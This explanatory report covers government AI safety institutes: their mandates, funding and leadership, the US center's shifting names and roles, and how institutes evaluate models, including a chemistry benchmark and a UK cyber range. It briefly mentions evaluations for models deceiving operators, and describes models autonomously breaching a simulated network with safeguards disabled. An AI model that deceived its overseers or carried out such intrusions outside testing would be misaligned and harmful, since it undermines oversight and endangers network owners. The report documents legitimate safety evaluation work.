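# Government AI safety institutes, voluntary standards and the release of federal data

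## What a government AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up its own in February 2024. Researchers at these institutes test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping an attacker break into a computer network. They share their findings with governments and the companies that built the models, and publish advice on how others should test.

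Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies that dealt only with the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Such an institute cannot fine a developer and largely depends on companies agreeing to have their models tested. The European Union's AI Office does similar technical work but is also a regulator, since it enforces the EU's AI Act.

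The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It now appears on NIST's page as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's current term for AI of every kind. "The US center" here refers to the institute under any of these names.

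Some members of Congress want to give the US center a basis in law and, in the same bill, have the government publish more data for training and testing AI. The center would not publish the data itself. Under the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy would decide which data deserve federal money first, and agencies would list the datasets they create or improve in their own data inventories. Two other bills, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence-Ready Data Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act* (2026), would have NIST's director write guidelines on how to prepare such data, and neither mentions the center. The center's small part, under the innovation bill, would be to develop best practices on the minimum quality of scientific data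 for training AI models.

The center is less separate from the White House in practice than on paper. In October 2026 Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relayed a report by the news site The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center six months earlier. One was Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The administration also planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. If the report is right, Kratsios, who would set the priorities for federal data, already helps to run the body that tests models.

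### The first institutes

The model for these institutes came from Britain. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus its work on the most advanced AI models, and in September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November, the last day of an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. According to the institute's *Fourth progress report*, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on AI safety at the summit, and 11 countries and the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations.

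The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave several reasons for states to test AI models that companies already test. The companies that made the strongest models did most of the testing themselves, to no common standard of quality, and nobody outside could verify the results. At the launch, the UK government said that developers should not be "marking their own homework". The paper also argued that only governments could supply the very sensitive knowledge needed for tests that bear on national security, and that ministers would struggle to design good rules for a technology they understood poorly.

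The founding paper also stated explicitly that the institute would not make regulations, take responsibility for decisions to release a model, or declare any system "safe". Testing cannot support such a declaration, because evaluators can miss an ability that a more skilled or more patient user would draw out of the same model. A clean result shows only that the testers did not find a danger with the methods they used.

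The United States announced its institute at the same summit, on 1 November, in the week that President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute's main concern as evaluating the most advanced models, but the specific tasks it listed began with standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content. The institute would also provide test environments for researchers. The British plan, by contrast, put the government's own testing first. Japan chose a more modest role. Araujo and colleagues reported that its institute would examine evaluation methods and draw on work done abroad, but would not do its own research and development.

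### Why the United States chose a measurement agency

Congress founded NIST in 1901 because American industry suffered from what NIST (2009) calls "a second-rate measurement infrastructure", behind those of Britain and Germany. Its scientists work on subjects including atomic clocks, materials and computer chips, and help industry agree on how to measure things. IEEE's *NIST* notes that the agency does not regulate industries or enforce standards.

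That background suited the government's view that nobody yet knew how to measure the safety of an AI model. Two laboratories can test the same model for hacking skill and reach different scores because one allowed it more time, better tools or more attempts. NIST invited companies, universities and civil society groups to join a consortium in support of the institute, and its notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, referred to establishing "a new measurement science". By July 2024 the consortium had 280 members.

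Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, defended the choice that month in an interview published as CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She conceded that it is unusual for one government body to do research, run tests and issue guidance. But she argued that with so many basic questions open, each activity had to inform the others, and that NIST had long worked this way. She also linked the institute's lack of regulatory power to its need to be nimble, because frontier models were changing so fast. She expected companies to cooperate, since a serious accident would hurt their business.

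Biden's executive order placed one requirement on developers, which was to report to the government on models trained with more than about 10^26 computing operations and on their safety tests of those models. Kelly explained that the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, handled this requirement rather than the institute because the bureau had the legal authority. The institute could learn from the bureau's work without having to enforce anything itself.

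*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity* (McBride, 2024) argues that once NIST judges particular AI systems, interested parties have a reason to lobby for the results they want, and NIST could lose the reputation for neutrality on which its other work depends. The paper cites press reports that some NIST staff threatened to resign in March 2024 over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to lead the institute's safety work. McBride still thought NIST was probably a good place for the institute, so the worry is mainly about political pressure. The White House role reported in 2026 makes that worry more pressing, though it is not evidence that anyone has distorted a test result.

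### Five terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. In 2024, the UK institute tested whether models could provide expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone might use to cause harm. Other evaluations test safeguards, such as whether a user can talk the model out of refusing a dangerous request. Still others test for behavior that might lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving an operator.

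A guideline is advice that an agency publishes on its own authority. Outsiders may comment on a draft but do not vote on it, and the final text has no legal force. The best-known American example in this field is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which NIST (2023) described as "a voluntary resource" for organizations that want to manage the risks of their AI systems. NIST (2026) released a draft of its successor for public comment in December 2026.

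The members of a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the engineers' association IEEE, draft and approve voluntary consensus standards. No one has to follow these standards unless a law or contract requires it. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, sets out how an organization should manage its AI systems. People often call NIST's guidelines "standards" too, although a government agency writes them. Araujo and colleagues treated the documents that NIST and the US institute had published by 2024 as the beginning of a standardization process, but did not count them as standard-setting.

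Conformity assessment means checking that a product or process meets a standard. A firm can do this itself or bring in someone else, such as an auditor who examines its procedures against ISO/IEC 42001 and issues a certificate. Data can be assessed too, and the House data bill would allow NIST to run pilot programs on how to check datasets.

Data are AI-ready when they are formatted, labeled, documented and maintained so that developers can use them to train or test AI models. For example, an archive of weather satellite measurements is AI-ready if a program can download it in bulk, the documentation explains what each value means and how reliable it is, and the agency keeps the archive up to date. If the agency published the same measurements as scanned tables, people could read them, but they would be of little use for training a model.

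### How tests, standards and data depend on one another

A new evaluation usually starts as one team's method. The team decides which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and who grades the answers. Once the team writes these choices down, other laboratories can repeat the test and find its faults, and an agency can recommend the improved version as a guideline. The US center is at this stage with tests of "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using an AI system. It published a draft in November 2026, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. A standards body could later turn such a method into a standard.

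Testing methods have to come early in this sequence because many other standards rest on them. Until people agree on metrics, a standard can't meaningfully require a certain level of performance or define an effective safeguard. NIST made this argument in a 2024 plan for international work on AI standards, which Araujo and colleagues quote at length. The plan added that some methods might need more study first, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Setting a standard too soon risks locking in a poor test. Kelly made a similar point about the institute's guidance, saying that "what is true now may not be true in six months".

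Standards help testers mainly by making their results comparable. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly for CSIS, gave a hypothetical example in which the European Union requires a safety score of 10 from a model and the United States accepts a 5. The two can disagree about how much risk to accept and still use the same test, provided that a 5 means the same thing in both places. If it does not, a company has to maintain separate compliance departments, with separate science behind them, for each market. This is also the best argument for an institute without powers of its own, which can supply the measure and leave legislators to set the limit.

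Evaluations and standards both depend on data. An evaluation needs tasks and a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones, and a standard for that evaluation has to specify what data it uses. Under the Senate innovation bill, NIST would support testing standards that may cover both training and evaluation data, and the White House science office would choose federal datasets with both uses in mind.

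Data release is less closely connected to a safety institute's work than their appearance in one bill suggests. The other two data bills are about training and developing AI, and do not mention testing models as a purpose. More important, published data are poorly suited to the tests that matter most to a safety institute. Developers may train a model on any public question, and the model may then repeat an answer it has seen, so evaluators need held-out test questions, which they keep secret. Tests on weapons or cyberattacks may also draw on knowledge that no government would publish. Open federal data can support shared tests in fields such as weather forecasting, but an institute has to create and protect its own test data for its most sensitive evaluations.

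## What the national institutes are tasked to do and what powers they have

An institute needs specialists, money and the cooperation of developers to write secret tests and run them on unreleased models. The US center has no firm legal claim to any of these. The Commerce Department established it, and although Congress has funded it, no act of Congress sets out its tasks. A commerce secretary can rename the center and rewrite its mandate without asking Congress, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025.

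### One center, three names

According to the General Services Administration's (GSA) *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), the U.S. AI Safety Institute, as the center was first called, would create evaluation tools, test models and their safeguards, issue guidance on safety and risk management, and conduct technical research. Federal agencies had no standard way to evaluate an AI system before using it. GSA, which buys goods and services for other agencies, expected a central source of tests to save the government billions of dollars, though it gave no calculation.

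On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The department gave the center six tasks:

- write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards
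- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may put national security at risk
- assess the abilities of American and adversary systems, and how widely people use foreign ones
- look for security flaws, backdoors and covert foreign influence in adversaries' systems
- develop and run evaluations with other agencies, including the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies
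- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and work for American dominance of international AI standards

None of them includes the word "safety". The center's guidelines now concern security, and its evaluations should focus on "demonstrable risks". The department gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. That wording does not rule out or require tests for loss of human control, though it is hard to call a danger demonstrable when nobody has yet observed it.

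Much of the earlier work continued. The center stayed inside NIST, kept testing models by agreement with their developers and kept writing guidance. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to establish the center in law, said at a House hearing in January 2026 that the two versions had "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The clearest additions concern other countries. The original institute already had a plan for working with foreign governments on standards, as Araujo and colleagues noted, but the purpose of the international work changed from agreeing on methods with other governments to outcompeting them.

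Seven weeks later, the White House added to the list in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It told the center to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and to study whether Chinese models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points or censor their answers. It also told NIST, including the center, to publish guidelines for federal agencies to run their own evaluations. The center would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. The plan is a statement of policy, so these tasks have no more basis in statute than the six from June.

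The center has acted on at least two of the plan's ideas. In March 2026 it agreed to give GSA tools and advice for choosing benchmarks, interpreting the scores and trying out models in real federal work. GSA and NIST also promised checklists that other agencies could use. The agreement addresses the problem GSA described in 2024, under a different president. NIST reports that the center has also assessed several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

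Under its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the center has the same six tasks on NIST's page as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that it now works on standards with "NIST staff", where the earlier text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024, updated November 2026), NASA's explainer on AI, traces the new term to Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence".

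Four of the six tasks are mainly about evaluations, and two mention standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, would reverse that emphasis. He said at the January hearing that standards work was "the focus that they should have", MeriTalk reported. If he now helps to manage the center, as reported, his preference may influence its work more than the published list of tasks does.

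### Money, staff and leadership

Congress first funded the institute in the fiscal 2024 budget, with up to $10 million. NIST's overall budget fell by nearly 12% that year, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. Obernolte and Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, asked for another $10 million in the last round of spending bills before July 2024 but did not get it.

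The center's funding for fiscal 2026 was again set at up to $10 million, about half of one percent of the $1.85 billion that NIST received in total. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes Congress's statement on how NIST should spend its money, which requires "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement.

A second source of money is running out. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology, gave the institute $10 million in July 2024. Stevens called this a one-time grant, while *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, describes it as a loan spread over two years. Transformer adds half of it to the appropriation and gets a total of about $15 million for 2026. The center can't count on more from the fund, whose legal authority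 lapsed on 12 December 2025, freezing nearly $200 million. FedScoop reported in January that a spending bill would revive the fund only until 30 September 2026.

Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff at the institute in 2024. It is still small, though Transformer wrote in summer 2026 that many people rate its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher whose appointment caused trouble in 2024, was still its head of AI safety that summer.

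Its leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over that month and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official described the appointment as interim from the outset. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks.

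The center still had no permanent leader on 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. This fits the account relayed by Reuters of the planned move to the White House, where the three officials concerned would answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Raman formally runs the center for Commerce, but in practice at least two other people, both of whom work for the president, have a say in it.

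### Bodies in other countries

Britain's institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, like the American one, has no statute of its own. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The American institute had a similar change of name four months later, but the British one did not take on the task of opposing foreign regulation, and it continued to study how humans might lose control of AI systems.

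The British institute is also much larger than the US center. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times the center's and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press report that ABC News carried puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of the institute's. The two funding ratios differ because the first is based on $15 million for the center and the second on only the $10 million from Congress. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

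The European Union's AI Office has powers that the other institutes lack. It is part of the European Commission, and the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and order the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. Since August 2026 the Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Araujo and colleagues wrote that the office regulates the whole AI market in the EU, which slightly overstates its role, since national authorities enforce many of the rules on particular uses of AI.

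Most other governments have attached their institutes to existing organizations. The table compares these institutes with the three larger bodies. Araujo and colleagues collected the amounts for the EU, Singapore and Canada in 2024. A dash means no reliable figure is at hand.

| Body | Where it sits | Main work | Power over developers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: the US center | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Evaluations, guidelines, help with voluntary standards | None | About $15 million (2026) |
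| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Evaluations, research | None | About $80–90 million a year (2026) |
| European Union: AI Office | European Commission | Enforcement, codes of practice, evaluations | Can demand information, restrict models and fine developers | €46.5 million to set up |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | A public agency for information technology | Evaluation methods and guides | None | – |
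| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | A state-funded electronics research institute | Evaluations, research | None | – |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, at a university | Research, evaluations | None | $37 million to set up the centre (2022) |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Ministry of innovation and industry | Research, evaluations | None | C$50 million |
| India: AI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Research through universities and other partners | None | – |
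| France: INESIA | Prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Coordination of existing public laboratories and agencies | None | – |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Evaluations, advice to regulators | None | A$29.9 million (announced 2025) |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | A network of universities and laboratories | Research, dialogue with foreign institutes | None | – |

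The budgets are not strictly comparable, because some cover one year and others several, and the Singaporean sum paid for a research centre on digital trust two years before the government designated the centre an AI safety institute.

Among countries without a powerful office like the EU's, South Korea has gone furthest in giving its safety institute a legal basis. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for the institute, so a minister can cite the statute when asking for staff or money. The science ministry still enforces the act, which shows that a legal basis doesn't necessarily bring legal powers. This distinction is easy to miss in the American debate, where the main proposals for codifying the US center would give it a legal basis but few legal powers.

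China's position is the hardest to describe. Araujo and colleagues examined an earlier Chinese AI Safety Network in 2024 and found little government involvement and no sign that it had started any projects of its own. The association in the table dates from February 2025. It gives foreign institutes a counterpart to talk to, but it is a group of institutions that were already studying AI safety, and the Chinese state regulates AI through other bodies.

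### How far they share a model

Araujo and colleagues describe the British, American and Japanese institutes of 2024 as following one model, in which an institute is technical, concerned only with safety, and without regulatory powers. Two years later that description fits less well, even for those three countries. Britain and the United States have both removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The American center must also assess foreign competitors and defend American companies against foreign rules, which is work for a trade or intelligence office as much as for a safety institute. The institutes still mostly lack regulatory powers. Of the eleven bodies in the table, only the EU's can compel a developer to do anything.

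The institutes' work on standards differs more than the shared word suggests, and none of them writes voluntary consensus standards. The US center writes guidelines and helps companies take part in standards work. Japan's institute has published guides on how to evaluate and red-team a model. The EU's AI Office oversees codes of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. A Japanese guide and a European code may recommend similar tests, but a developer that ignores the code has to show the regulator in some other way that it complies with the Act.

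Testing is a more common task, but its depth varies widely. The British and American institutes test frontier models themselves, often before release. Canada, Singapore and India rely heavily on universities and other research partners. France coordinates public bodies that already worked on cybersecurity, computer science and product testing, and set up no new laboratory. Australia's institute, the youngest, advises ministers and regulators on where new AI capabilities might fall outside existing law.

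Araujo and colleagues expected some of this, suggesting that a second wave of institutes might give innovation and the benefits of AI equal weight with safety, and that this could happen in France and India. They did not foresee that the United States would move in the same direction. The institutes are now better described as sharing one activity, evaluation, which governments have placed inside very different organizations for different reasons.

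### The international network

Governments tried to connect these institutes almost as soon as they created them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to work together on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met that November in San Francisco. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India were not among them. The United States was the network's first chair.

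The members set out to share research on risks, develop good testing practices, find common ways to interpret results, and make tools available to countries with less expertise. As part of this work, several institutes ran the same tests on the same model and compared their results. These comparisons can reveal differences that no institute would notice alone, such as differences in how each team translated the questions.

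From June 2025 the American member, which held the chair, had a new mandate to resist foreign regulation and secure dominance over international standards, while the EU's member was preparing to enforce the largest AI law in the world. Institutes with such different duties can still use the same test, but they became much less likely to agree on what a developer should do about a bad result.

In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reflecting this narrower purpose, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The new name, too, omits "safety", as well as "institutes", which was an awkward word for the EU's regulator. The narrower purpose may help the network survive, because measurement is the part of its work that governments need whether they are hostile to AI regulation or committed to it.

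The network can't require members to share models, tests or results. Much of the closer cooperation therefore happens between pairs of governments. The American and British institutes have a memorandum of understanding on shared research and testing, though Transformer suggests that the British side has been better at doing that work.

### Working without the power to compel

The lack of legal power matters least when a developer publishes its model. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. The US center needs no agreement to test these, and it can remove their safeguards to see what the models can do. This makes its task of assessing Chinese systems comparatively easy. The leading American companies keep their models on their own servers, so the center depends on them for access before release, versions without safeguards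 and information about how they trained the models.

Voluntary agreements supply some of that access. The center had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, but in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed their description from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. Without published terms, outsiders can't check how early the center sees a model or what happens if a company refuses a particular test. President Trump's voluntary pact with the leading companies in September has a similar weakness. Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing", and as of November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance, according to a report ABC News carried.

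The same report contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes vehicles, publishes the results and sets binding standards. The US center tests AI models, but it has no authority to set binding standards and has partly lost control over publishing its results. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, and members of Congress began asking about the change in August. The center's page includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model Z.ai released on 16 June, so the halt either began later that month or did not apply to that report. The center still publishes guidance, including a draft on measuring uplift, and NIST has announced practices for preparing for incidents while companies train and evaluate models. The restriction seems to affect findings about particular models, the part of the center's work that outsiders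 most need to judge whether those models are dangerous.

A dispute over two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in June 2026 showed how little influence those findings can have inside the government as well. The Commerce Department used export controls to block the models. According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested the technology days before it went offline, and officials briefed Fall on what it could do. Yet the decision resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The account depends partly on unnamed sources, and private advice is hard to trace, so the center may have had more influence than it appears. But the department plainly had a way to compel a developer, and that power belonged to a different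 office from the one that employed the testers.

Britain is the best evidence that an institute can do a good deal without such powers. Transformer reported that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the US center. This measure is imperfect because developers decide what to include and the center may pass on its findings confidentially. The British institute is also better connected within its own government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 it appointed an interim director who had been the chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

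More money would let the US center test more models and hire more people. Kratsios told Congress that the center would benefit from greater resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The British institute's position also owes something to its connections, so the move toward the White House could help the US center. Reuters notes that the center has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before release. If its officials work next to the people who run that framework, their results may reach decision-makers sooner. But they would then have less freedom to report a result that the White House did not want, and no statute would protect them if they did.

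## How an institute tests an AI model

An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. Most of the work starts long before the model arrives, when the testers decide which danger to test for and build the tasks. Once they have the model, they run it on those tasks, score the results and decide what to publish.

### Getting access

The US center announced its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said they would provide for "pre-deployment evaluations and other research". According to *Center for AI Standards and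 Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, an entry in the Digital Policy Alert database, the center can assess a model before and after its release, and the developer may supply a version with reduced safeguards or none.

If an institute tests a model before release, the developer still has time to retrain it, strengthen its safeguards or delay the launch in response. Testing after release covers the product people use, which may have different safeguards and tools from the version the testers saw earlier.

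Testers want a version without safeguards because a refusal hides what a model can do. If a model declines to answer a question about a toxic chemical, the testers learn that the safeguard worked on that wording, but not whether the model can provide the answer, which a more persistent user might obtain. Turning the safeguards off lets them measure the model's capabilities, but the result may overstate what an ordinary user would get, so a thorough evaluation needs both versions.

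For joint research, the center uses a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Congress created CRADAs in 1986 to help federal laboratories work with companies. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and expertise but cannot pay its partner, while the partner can also contribute money. The laboratory can keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years. These terms suit a center with a small budget, though a partner that covers its own expenses will want something in return. The center has signed CRADAs with Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, and, NIST reports, with the non-profit OpenMined.

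An executive order of June 2026 called for another route to early access, a voluntary framework that would give the government leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing ...", an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls the result licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing how the government uses the 30 days or what happens after a bad test result.

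An institute can run a test in thirty days but can rarely build one in that time. The British institute spent five months building the simulated company network on which it tested OpenAI's models in November 2026. Scale and the US center took 20 months from announcing their partnership to publishing their first test, on chemistry. An institute that waits for a new model before designing its tests will usually finish them after the model's public release.

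### Choosing a danger and building the tasks

Scale built the chemistry test, DualChem, and the center and other government experts helped define its scope and question categories. Scale had asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This division of work makes sense because government specialists know more about which chemical threats matter, and Scale had more experience writing questions for AI models.

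Earlier safety tests often used plainly harmful requests. DualChem instead uses "dual-use" questions, which a legitimate researcher and someone with bad intentions might both ask. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave FedScoop the example of how to synthesize a protein, a process that can produce a useful material or a dangerous one. To handle such questions well, a model has to weigh how much an answer would help a student against how much it would help an attacker, rather than look for alarming words.

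Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked each one before Scale included it. The questions cover laboratory work, including molecule design, synthesis, purification and validation. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that Scale then tested more than 30 frontier models. On average they answered about 50% correctly, and the best models reached about 67%.

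A high score on this test is a warning that the model can give competent help with work that might be harmful. Because the score alone doesn't show how much a model adds to what a person already knows, Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry. They scored about 32% without AI and about 48% with it.

The assisted participants scored about the same as an average model working alone, perhaps because they mostly passed on the model's answers. The comparison is loose because Sehwag's announcement omits the number of participants, which model they used and whether they answered all 600 questions. The participants were not beginners, so the result may not apply to people without training in chemistry. Producing a dangerous substance also requires equipment, materials and practical skill, so correct answers alone do not show that someone could do it.

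DualChem also tested whether models recognize risk. Models often identified a question as potentially dual-use but still gave a substantive answer. Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but "we actually don't see this dependency". The models' ratings of how serious the risk was agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. This is probably the most useful finding for developers, because it suggests that a model's ability to notice a sensitive subject is a poor basis for deciding what it should refuse.

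Scale has a commercial interest in more tests of this kind. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the company "could easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. That interest is a reason for the center to check the scores itself before an agency relies on them, although it does not make the scores wrong.

### Running the model

To test a model on DualChem, a program only has to send each question and record the answer. Testing whether a model can carry out a long task on its own takes more equipment. Testers connect the model to a computer, and a program passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output. The model uses that output to choose its next command. This continues until the model reaches the goal or hits a limit on time or spending.

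The British institute, known as AISI, uses this method on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practicing attack and defense. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulated a small company network with weak defenses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the series of harder ranges the institute then built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

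Zero Energy is the hardest of these ranges so far. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The builders deliberately left a weak path for the model to find in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy, where they followed many of the security practices that experts recommend to real companies. The aim is to test whether a model can find and use a way in by itself, according to AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team in the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

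The team tested three OpenAI models, using the oldest, GPT-5.6 Sol, for comparison. The table shows the median time and cost of successful runs.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. No human helped the models in any of the runs. AISI noted that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its ranges before.

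Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of a high success rate, even though the number of runs is small. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions were 78%, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably higher than 78%.

The test conditions favored the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours and shut it out, but this test doesn't measure how often that would happen.

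The setup error matters less for the comparison between models. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed every time, the error can't explain why the newer models succeeded. The safest conclusion is that OpenAI's models became much better at this kind of attack within a few months. Finding out how well they would do against a defended company would require a test with defenders.

AISI had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra and, as Constantin reports, tested it from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched the model. Twelve runs of that length would not fit into four days one after another, so the team must have run several at once. Testing a model during such early access therefore requires computing power and ready-made copies of the test environment, as well as the developer's permission.

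Zero Energy is also already too easy for one of its main purposes, measuring whether new models are better than earlier ones. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Once a model succeeds every time, testers can still compare its speed and cost with those of later models, but success rates can't show further improvement. AISI needs another range, and if that also takes five months to build, a new model may beat it on first use as well.

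### Scoring the results

A score on a question-and-answer test is an estimate, because the test contains only some of the questions that its designers could have asked. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a margin of error. For a score p on n questions, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The best models on DualChem scored about 67% on 600 questions:

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 600) ≈ 0.038

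The margin is about 3.8 percentage points, so the range runs from about 63% to 71%. If Scale wrote many more sets of 600 similar questions and calculated a range from each, about 95% of those ranges would contain the model's true score on questions of that kind. To halve the margin, Scale would need four times as many questions, or 2,400, each written by one expert and checked by another.

The gap between the best models and the average of 50% is far larger than this margin, so it is almost certainly real. A five-point gap between two models, such as 67% and 62%, would be much less certain, because the margin on the difference is about 5.4 points if the two scores are treated as independent. Testers can reduce this margin by comparing the models question by question, since a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

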